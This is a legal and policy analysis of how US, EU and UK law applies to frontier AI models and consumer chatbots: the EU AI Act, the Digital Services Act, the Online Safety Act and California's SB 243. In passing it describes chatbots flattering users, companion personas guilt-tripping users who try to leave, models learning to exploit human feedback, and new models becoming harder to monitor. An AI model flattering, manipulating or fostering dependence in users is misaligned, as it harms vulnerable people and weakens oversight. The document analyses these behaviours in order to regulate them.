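In September 2026, opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive AI bill is still pending in Congress, even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it.

In June, Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, soon after launching it. *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, calls this a "federal suspension" but attributes the suspension to Anthropic in a heading. Both descriptions would be true if Anthropic was obeying an order or agreeing to a request.

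Neither description identifies a legal authority. The order can't have rested on a state frontier law, since none of them lets officials block a release and only California's was in force. No federal law required approval for new models either, and supporters of mandatory reviews were still trying to pass one three months later. If the government did issue an order, it probably relied on a broader power, such as its control over exports or its emergency economic powers. Those powers were designed for foreign threats, and a company could challenge their use against a product for American customers.

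The suspension is therefore good evidence that federal officials can get a model taken offline when they are worried enough and the developer cooperates, but weak evidence that they could legally force a developer that refused. They are also much less likely to seek the suspension of a consumer chatbot, because a persona that makes users dependent doesn't threaten national security in the way a model capable of hacking might.

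### For and against preemption

Supporters of preemption argue that AI models are national products and that one state shouldn't set the rules for the rest. OpenAI's Chris Lehane made a similar case against California's approach in 2025, saying the country leads best on economic competitiveness and national security when it has clear national rules. The federal government also has expertise that the states lack. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a laboratory with no state equivalent, tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release and used it to find new software flaws.

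These are good arguments for a national law, but weaker arguments for removing state laws before one exists. The federal center relies on developers' cooperation to test models, and a company that stopped cooperating would face no penalty under SB 53 unless it had promised such tests in its framework. If Congress overrode the three frontier laws and did not replace them, companies could again ignore their frameworks without legal consequences. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote, "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," criticizing companies that now ask for regulation but recently tried to overturn most state AI laws.

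OpenAI now prefers what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the national standard. Calvin replied that this "seems kinda like normal federalism". The approach has worked reasonably well so far, given how closely New York and Illinois followed California. Lehane still wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and expects the first real chance for one in early 2027, with the new Congress.

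The effect on state laws would depend largely on how Congress worded the federal one. Congress could set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones, or it could prohibit stricter ones. It could also displace only laws written specifically for AI. California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive in that case, because it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to every business. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 53 partly on the ground that states should rely on consumer protection laws instead, as Bonta has largely done.

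The laws on children's use of chatbots are safer from preemption than the frontier laws. In his December order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a national AI law that would override many state laws, but he told them not to propose overriding state protections for children.

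## EU AI Act rules for the model

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can, in extreme cases, order a company to take a model off the market. None of the American state frontier laws gives officials this power. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers free chatbots through duties on the developer of the underlying model, a ban on certain manipulative practices, and a duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

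Price makes no difference to any of the three. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, describes a provider as anyone who develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under their own name, even "free of charge". OpenAI is the provider of both the model GPT-6 Astra and the system ChatGPT.

| Route | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
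|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | The model's provider | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Providers and professional users of any AI system | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Telling people they are talking to AI | The system's provider | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

### Duties for the most advanced models

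The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject that argument.

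The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. One criterion is the number of registered users, so a free chatbot's popularity can count toward its model's designation, but only alongside measures of capability. The chairs who drafted the safety rules for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

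A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model has none of these duties. According to Freshfields, if the start-up trains the model further, the Commission generally treats it as a provider only when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. New instructions and a memory feature don't count towards that threshold because they involve no extra training.

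A provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

1. Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks it could pose in the EU.
3. Track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and hacking.

The third duty comes closest to covering harms to individual users. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI contributed only indirectly. California's list of reportable incidents is much narrower. If a chatbot encouraged a user in the EU to die by suicide, its maker would find it much harder to justify not reporting the death under the Act than under California's law.

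### How the Code of Practice turns duties into steps

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers how to evaluate a model and how much risk is too much, which the Act leaves open. The Code is voluntary, and independent experts drafted it with companies, academics and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk.

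Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company first writes a safety framework. It then identifies each model's systemic risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and repeats the process until every risk is acceptable, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The company must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it launches.

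The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company must send its first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

The Code of Practice requires companies to address four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each one, they must write scenarios showing how the harm could happen in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Code therefore goes further on manipulation than most company frameworks. Even without capability tiers for manipulation, OpenAI must decide how much of that risk to accept and justify its decision to the AI Office.

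Companies have had to work out the method as they go. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories discussed which manipulation scenarios to consider at a meeting of their taskforce. They also discussed pooling their forecasts of when models will reach dangerous levels of capability.

### Whether flattery or dependence would count

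The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The distortion has to target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code particularly emphasizes influence that builds up over many turns of conversation, and influence that people can't reasonably detect, which could damage democracy and fundamental rights.

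Ordinary sycophancy fits parts of this definition. Cheng and colleagues found that a flattering chatbot made people more confident they were right in a quarrel, which is a change in belief, and ChatGPT's EU audience is a large population. But ordinary sycophancy probably isn't "strategic", as the definition requires, because it doesn't steer users toward a particular view. If two flatmates each ask about the same argument, the chatbot may tell both of them they are right. A model that used flattery to win votes for a candidate would meet the definition.

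Emotional dependence is a closer case. A company that tunes a persona to keep lonely people talking does have a strategy, and the persona tailors its approach to each user. But the Act itself presents a second obstacle, because it limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Companion apps running on much weaker models also produce attachment, so a company could reasonably answer that dependence is a risk of chatbots in general and not of frontier models.

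The Code also requires companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones, including risks to public health and to society. A signatory with 100 million European users should therefore at least consider whether its chatbot is making many of them dependent. It may well conclude that the risk is too small or too poorly understood to count, and that conclusion is easy to defend because the evidence so far consists mostly of small correlations and short trials.

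### Who signed, and what happens to those who didn't

When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt a company from the law. Meta must show by other means that it meets the same duties, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and that signing one creates no presumption of compliance, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets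 a fine.

The main practical difference is that a company that has not signed has more to explain. It must design its own steps and persuade the AI Office that they are as good as the known list a signatory can point to.

### The ban on manipulation

The second route has no compute threshold, so it applies to a companion app built by two people as much as to ChatGPT. Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if all of these elements are present.

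Suppose a companion persona answers every goodbye by pleading with the user to stay a little longer, as some companion apps have done. It says it will be lonely and doesn't understand what it did wrong.

The first element requires a technique that is subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The plea works through guilt and gives the user no useful information. It also implies suffering that the company has no good reason to believe is real. If the designers wrote the plea into the persona's instructions, it probably meets this element.

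A habit that the persona picked up in training is harder to assess. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 4 February 2025, accept that a system can be manipulative without anyone intending it, for example because it learned to exploit human feedback during training. However, a company that took proper precautions against such behaviour has a better defence. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission is likely to argue.

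The plea must also distort the user's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The company need not have intended this effect. Staying after saying goodbye is a decision, and the company's A/B tests may contain the best evidence that the plea affects it. If users who get the plea stay ten minutes longer than users who get a simple "good night", the company would find it hard to argue that the plea changes nothing, though it could still argue that those users knew what they were doing.

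Significant harm is the hardest element to prove, and ten extra minutes of chat does not qualify. Recital 29, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act (European Union, 2024), describes significant harm as sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or on finances, which can accumulate over time. A regulator would therefore want to show months of lost sleep, withdrawal from friends or self-harm, and to connect them to the pleas. The guidelines offer some support for such a case with the example of a companionship app whose human-like emotional cues make users attached to it and feed addiction-like behaviour, possibly resulting in suicidal behaviour.

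A related ban makes a case easier to prove when the user is a child. It covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it doesn't require a manipulative or deceptive technique. The system must still distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, so this ban protects a lonely adult only if a listed one also applies.

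A persona that pleads with healthy adults would therefore probably fall outside the ban, but one that pleads with a suicidal fifteen-year-old would be at real risk of breaking the law if the company had seen the effect in its own data. Ordinary sycophancy is less likely to be banned, because agreeing with someone seldom impairs their judgment enough to cause significant harm, though it could if the person was having a psychotic episode.

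### Telling people they are talking to a machine

The third and simplest route is a transparency duty. Since 2 August 2026, a provider has had to design its chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission issued detailed guidelines on 20 July and announced them in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

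ChatGPT barely needs to change to meet the Act's duty to tell users they are talking to an AI. Providers of personas with human names and faces inside a messaging app have more to do, particularly if children use them, because the Act's recitals say providers should consider users' age and disabilities. But providers meet the duty early in a relationship that may last for months, and Cheng and colleagues found that a label alone does little to reduce the effect of flattery.

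Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. OpenAI is among more than 180 organizations that have signed a separate marking code, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. OpenAI's marks then covered media such as audio, and it planned to extend them to text as technical standards matured. The marks help other people recognize AI content but do little for the chatbot's user.

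### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The model rules applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to request documents, examine models, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion for breaching the model rules, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. OpenAI's maximum fine is lower for now because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year.

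A provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. GPT-4o qualifies for this transition period, but GPT-5 does not because OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their heavier duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

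By then the hack of Hugging Face had given the AI Office an obvious first case. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to 高. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, as reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

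The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (both accounts relayed in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

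Any case over the hacks would have to overcome the Act's research exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and the hacks happened during testing. The Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess risks from their internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers those risks. The exemption would not be an obstacle in a case about a chatbot that the public already uses.

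None of the reported questions concerns flattery or emotional dependence. The closest sign of interest was on 16 November, when the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed AI companions as a possible topic for future advice.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its best-known change delayed the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Those rules seldom matter for a general chatbot, for which other changes are more important.

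The AI Office is now the only authority that can enforce the Act against a chatbot if the chatbot's maker also developed its model, or if the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT meets both conditions, while Gemini and Meta AI meet at least the first. The office can therefore examine a chatbot's model, persona and disclosure label together, without waiting for 27 national regulators to agree.

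For these chatbots, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can accept binding commitments from a company instead of ruling against it. If a company defies an order, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of $50 billion, that would be nearly $7 million a day. The inspection power is limited because OpenAI, Google and Meta do much of their development work in the United States. The detailed procedure was still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute commented on it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

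The Omnibus also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Even if its maker never intended this, a general chatbot can break these bans if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards. These bans are much easier to apply to a consumer product than the ban on manipulation, because a regulator can type in a request and look at the result.

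Europe also has trouble finding people to do this work. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, three campaign groups warned that the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. National governments are further behind. According to 高, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. National authorities are responsible for most companion apps that run on another company's model, so the apps that rely most on emotional attachment may face the weakest enforcement.

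## EU and UK online safety rules for the service

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates the service people use, not the model behind it. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT in the law's strictest tier by designating it a very large online search engine (VLOSE). It was the first chatbot so designated. The only other VLOSEs at the time were Google Search and Microsoft's Bing.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

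OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly EU users, counting only people who used ChatGPT's web search. The threshold is 45 million. The Commission doesn't vouch for how companies calculate these numbers, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), but ChatGPT would fall below the threshold only if the true figure were less than 30% of the declared one.

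OpenAI had reported 120.4 million users in October 2025, and the Commission hoped to decide by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The harder question was whether a chatbot is a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets users enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and that "returns results in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives the full definition and the Commission's brief reasoning that ChatGPT qualifies as a "hybrid service" because it answers users partly by searching the web.

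The best argument for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine is the phrase "in any format", which allows a written summary as well as a list of links. The German media lawyer Tobias Mast makes this point in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) and adds that many people use ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines in its DSA reports since 2024, so the company had already accepted part of the argument.

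The best argument against the label is that an intermediary passes on or stores what other people have written, while ChatGPT writes its answers itself. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, said ChatGPT didn't seem to fit any of the DSA's three main categories of intermediary. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) replies that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' feedback. This reply is weak because storing a user's feedback doesn't make the answer the user's content.

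Mast calls the Commission's choice defensible, which seems right for answers that draw on websites and link to them. The choice is harder to defend when ChatGPT consults no website. A court may have to decide. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations and lost in the EU's General Court in 2025, but both are online shops, so neither case settled what a search engine is.

The Commission could have considered labelling ChatGPT a "very large online platform", a category for services that spread users' content to the public. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this would have treated the model's output as other people's material and given OpenAI a platform's protection from liability. OpenAI could still try to claim a liability exemption under the search label, because the DSA's exemptions are for intermediaries in general.

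Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine also weakens some protections for users. The DSA's bans on manipulative interface design and on using profiling to target ads at minors apply to online platforms, not search engines, although PPC Land lists the second ban among the rules that now apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI has to address these practices only as part of its wider duty to assess and reduce risks.

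### What OpenAI must do and when

The stricter duties begin in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Companies have four months to comply from the day the Commission notifies them, which can be later than the day it announces the decision. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) instead gives the end of November 2026, and PPC Land gives the end of December.

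**Risk assessment.** By the January deadline, and every year after that, OpenAI must assess the risks that come from ChatGPT's design, its related systems and the way people use it. These include illegal content, harm to minors, harm to physical and mental well-being, and threats to elections. OpenAI must also do an assessment before it launches a feature "likely to have a critical impact" on these risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be demanding for a company that changes its product so often. As with "substantially modified" in SB 53, the company first judges which changes count, but here a regulator can disagree and open a case.

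**Mitigation.** From the same date, OpenAI must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, which can include changes to ChatGPT's design. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University suggests that the Commission could require emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger.

**Independent audit.** An outside auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year, at OpenAI's expense. The first audit is due within a year of the duties starting, so by January 2028. OpenAI then has three months to publish the audit report along with its risk assessment. The public may therefore not see OpenAI's January 2027 assessment of ChatGPT's effect on mental well-being until spring 2028, though the Commission can see it much earlier.

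**Researcher access.** From January 2027, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. This could let outsiders see OpenAI's A/B tests, including whether a version that people used more also left them worse off. OpenAI could object that the data contains trade secrets or private conversations. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible in the service, and ChatGPT has little of that because most chats are private. Experience in Germany is discouraging. PPC Land reports that the German regulator had received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and that six of them had been withdrawn.

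**Advertisement repository.** OpenAI must publish a searchable archive of the ads in ChatGPT, showing who paid for each one, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. Each ad stays in the archive for a year after it last appears. The duty starts in January 2027 and covers the 27 EU countries, which leaves out four of the 31 European countries where OpenAI announced ads. The archive would help researchers find advertisers that target vulnerable people, but it wouldn't show whether ads had led OpenAI to make conversations longer.

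According to Verfassungsblog, estimates of what these duties cost a large platform range from $150 million to €260 million a year. Even the higher figure is well under 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. That amount would be a serious burden for a smaller company, but these duties don't apply to services with fewer than 45 million EU users.

### Where search ends and chat begins

The biggest uncertainty is whether the designation covers ordinary conversation. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, but it may not when the user then discusses whom to vote for, according to a Politico report that Stan cites. The Commission hadn't published its decision when Mast commented on 2 September, and its press release doesn't settle the point. MLex reports that a cross-party group in the European Parliament has asked the Commission whether search and chat are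 one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave a gap.

OpenAI can cite earlier designations to argue for a narrow reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking, not its private messages. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers. ChatGPT's search users alone were also enough to cross the threshold.

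The argument for a broad reading is that OpenAI must assess its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably such a system. The Commission says the designation lets it investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, "where applicable, any related system".

The choice of reading affects when OpenAI must consider the effects of ChatGPT's memory. Suppose that memory includes a user's loneliness since her divorce. She asks where she could meet people in her town, and ChatGPT searches the web and uses the stored information to choose among the results. OpenAI must consider how memory affects those results under either reading. Later that evening, she says she can't sleep, and ChatGPT brings up the divorce and comforts her for three hours without searching. Only the broader reading would require OpenAI to consider how memory affects that conversation.

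Under the narrow reading, the DSA's strictest duties don't apply to the second conversation. OpenAI would have to check whether memory distorts search results, for example by showing a user with an eating disorder more and more diet advice, but not whether memory makes people dependent on the chatbot.

Under the broad reading, OpenAI would have to assess both conversations. It would need evidence on whether people with memory switched on become lonelier or sleep less. It would also have to reduce any serious risk it found, perhaps by limiting what ChatGPT recalls in intimate conversations. If it planned a much more powerful memory, it might have to do the assessment before launch. An auditor would check the work, and researchers could ask for the data.

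The broad reading seems more workable, at least for features that search and chat share. In ChatGPT, the same model and memory serve both functions in the same window, and the model often decides whether to search, so a rule that covered some answers but not others would be very hard to apply. WhatsApp is different because users can easily tell a private message from a public channel, and there are strong privacy reasons to keep messages between two people outside the rules. The narrow reading is more plausible for a feature unconnected to search, such as a romantic persona that never uses the web.

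The DSA requires VLOSEs that use recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Bassini also raises the possibility that an answer shaped by memory counts as a recommendation, in which case OpenAI would have to offer ChatGPT without that personalization. This would change little in practice, because users can already switch memory off.

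### How the Commission enforces the duties

Mast notes that missing the January deadline has no automatic consequences for OpenAI. The Commission would have to start a case. It has sole authority over the systemic risk duties, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*, though it works with Ireland's media regulator because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

The Commission usually begins by requesting information, and it can fine a company that gives false or misleading answers. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings and later sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can reply to these. The case can end with binding commitments from the company or a decision that it broke the law. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide yearly turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $3 billion, twice the AI Act's maximum for breaching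 the model rules. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it finishes investigating.

The Commission's case against Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, took two years from designation to fine. The Commission designated Temu on 31 May 2024, opened proceedings five months later, issued preliminary findings on 28 July 2025, and fined the company €200 million on 28 May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first fine would come in late August 2028, by which time the company would probably have replaced every model it offers today.

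The Commission can move much faster against a single feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok hadn't assessed the risk of addiction first, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and that August made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. The case took 105 days. It is the closest precedent for an engagement feature in a chatbot, although the threat worked partly because TikTok could remove the rewards without damaging its main product.

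Addictive design is still a priority for the Commission. On 10 July 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Meta over the design of Instagram and Facebook. But political pressure could affect how strictly it enforces the rules. The United States has called European digital rules discriminatory and barred some of the people behind them from entering the country. Verfassungsblog warns that the Commission is exposed to this pressure because it is a political body as well as the enforcer.

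### Gemini, Meta AI and Grok

Google Search is a VLOSE, so the strictest tier of rules already covers the AI summaries in its results. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the researcher access rules to study whether the summaries take readers away from news sites. The Commission had not designated the separate Gemini app by 31 August. Mast expects it to designate other chatbots with similar search functions once they have enough users.

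Meta AI is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all of which the Commission has designated. Meta therefore has to consider the chatbot when it assesses the risks of Facebook and Instagram. It is less clear whether the same applies to WhatsApp, because its designation is based on Channels and most people talk to Meta AI in a private chat.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is part of the social network X. The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January 2026, after users made sexualized images of real people with Grok. The Commission didn't need to show that Grok itself had 45 million users, because X was already designated as a very large online platform.

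By contrast, if a standalone companion app has no web search and users can't share content publicly, it is probably neither a search engine nor a platform, so it would stay outside the strictest tier even with 100 million users.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

In *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) wrote that chatbots were in a "regulatory grey zone" under both the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act 2023.

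Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explained in an open letter in November 2024 which chatbots the Act covers. There are three routes:

1. The service lets users share content with one another, including characters they have made or text and images from a chatbot.
2. The chatbot searches more than one website or database, which makes it a search service.
3. The service provides pornographic material, in which case it must have effective age checks.

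An app where users publish their own characters falls under the first route, and ChatGPT's web search falls under the second. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time, without searching the web or producing pornography, was outside the Act as Parliament passed it, regardless of the company's size.

Services under the first two routes must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. If children are likely to use them, they must also protect children from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to block a service in the UK.

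Ofcom's first cases show the limits of the Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over images that people had made with Grok and shared on X. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. It also opened a case against Novi, which runs a companion chatbot, over its age checks for pornography, but the Act didn't cover whether the chatbot made its users dependent.

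In February 2026 the British government announced that it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to close the gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the duties on illegal content. In March it launched a consultation on children's lives online, which included possible limits on their use of chatbots.

The February plan covers more companies than the original Act, but only for illegal content. It would apply to a chatbot that produces child sexual abuse material, but not to one that flatters a lonely adult every night, because flattery is legal. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain only if it is intentional, and it would be difficult to show that anyone at the company intended a user to die. Rules for children could go further, since the Act's child safety duties already cover some legal but harmful content.

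### Data protection orders

European privacy regulators acted against chatbots before the online safety regulators did, and Italy's went furthest. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for using data without a valid legal basis and lacking adequate age checks, and opened a second inquiry into how the company trained its model. In March 2023 it also temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, which took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month, until OpenAI added privacy information and an age check. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign, but a court in Rome annulled that decision in March 2026. Ireland's regulator has concentrated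 on training data. In 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and X to stop using such posts to train Grok. Meta resumed its plans in 2025 after giving users a way to object. Privacy cases can change what a company collects and whether it checks ages, and a regulator can bring them against a small companion app as easily as against OpenAI. They address emotional dependence only indirectly, for example when a chatbot uses intimate details that it had no right to keep.

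## Companion chatbot and child safety laws

US states have written the most direct rules on how a chatbot may talk to its users. California's SB 243 mostly requires warnings and a plan for responding to suicidal users. New York's newest law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes much further and forbids chatbots to flatter children or claim to have feelings. Both laws apply regardless of the operator's revenue or the computing power behind its model.

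### What SB 243 requires

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), was signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives operators three duties towards all users. They must say clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. And they may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm.

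Under the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. SB 243 calls for "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts but sets no minimum success rate, so an operator that misses many suicidal users can still have a protocol.

Operators have three more duties when they know that a user is a minor:

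1. Tell the user that they are talking to AI.
2. Remind the user at least every three hours, during a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
3. Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Few teenagers will see the three-hour reminder, since OpenAI says fewer than 2% of them use ChatGPT for that long at a stretch. The rule on sexual content covers only images and direct instructions, so it might not apply to a written romantic role-play.

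The word "knows" gives companies an awkward incentive not to find out their users' ages, because a company that never asks can more easily say it didn't know a user was a child. Companies that estimate ages, as OpenAI does, will find it hard to say this about a user they have classed as a child.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The reports must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols. They may contain nothing else, so the public won't learn how many suicidal users the chatbot missed. The referral count will also be hard to interpret, since a high count could mean that many users were in distress or that the detector was very sensitive.

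SB 243 has a private right of action, so anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and either $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater. At $1,000 each, 100,000 successful claims against OpenAI would cost it $100 million. But each claimant would have to show that the violation injured them, which may be difficult if the operator's only mistake was a missing label.

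### Whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

ChatGPT clearly meets the first half of this definition. The second half depends on what a chatbot can do, even if OpenAI argues that it built ChatGPT for work and study. ChatGPT has a voice, a personality and a memory of earlier chats. OpenAI's own estimates of emotional attachment among its users are good evidence that the chatbot can meet some people's social needs. OpenAI would have a better argument about people who use ChatGPT without an account or memory, since the chatbot then has no obvious way to sustain a relationship.

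None of the three exclusions seems to help:

- **Business and productivity tools.** This exclusion covers bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance or productivity. People also use ChatGPT to talk about their divorces.
- **Video games.** The bot must be part of a game and unable to discuss unrelated topics.
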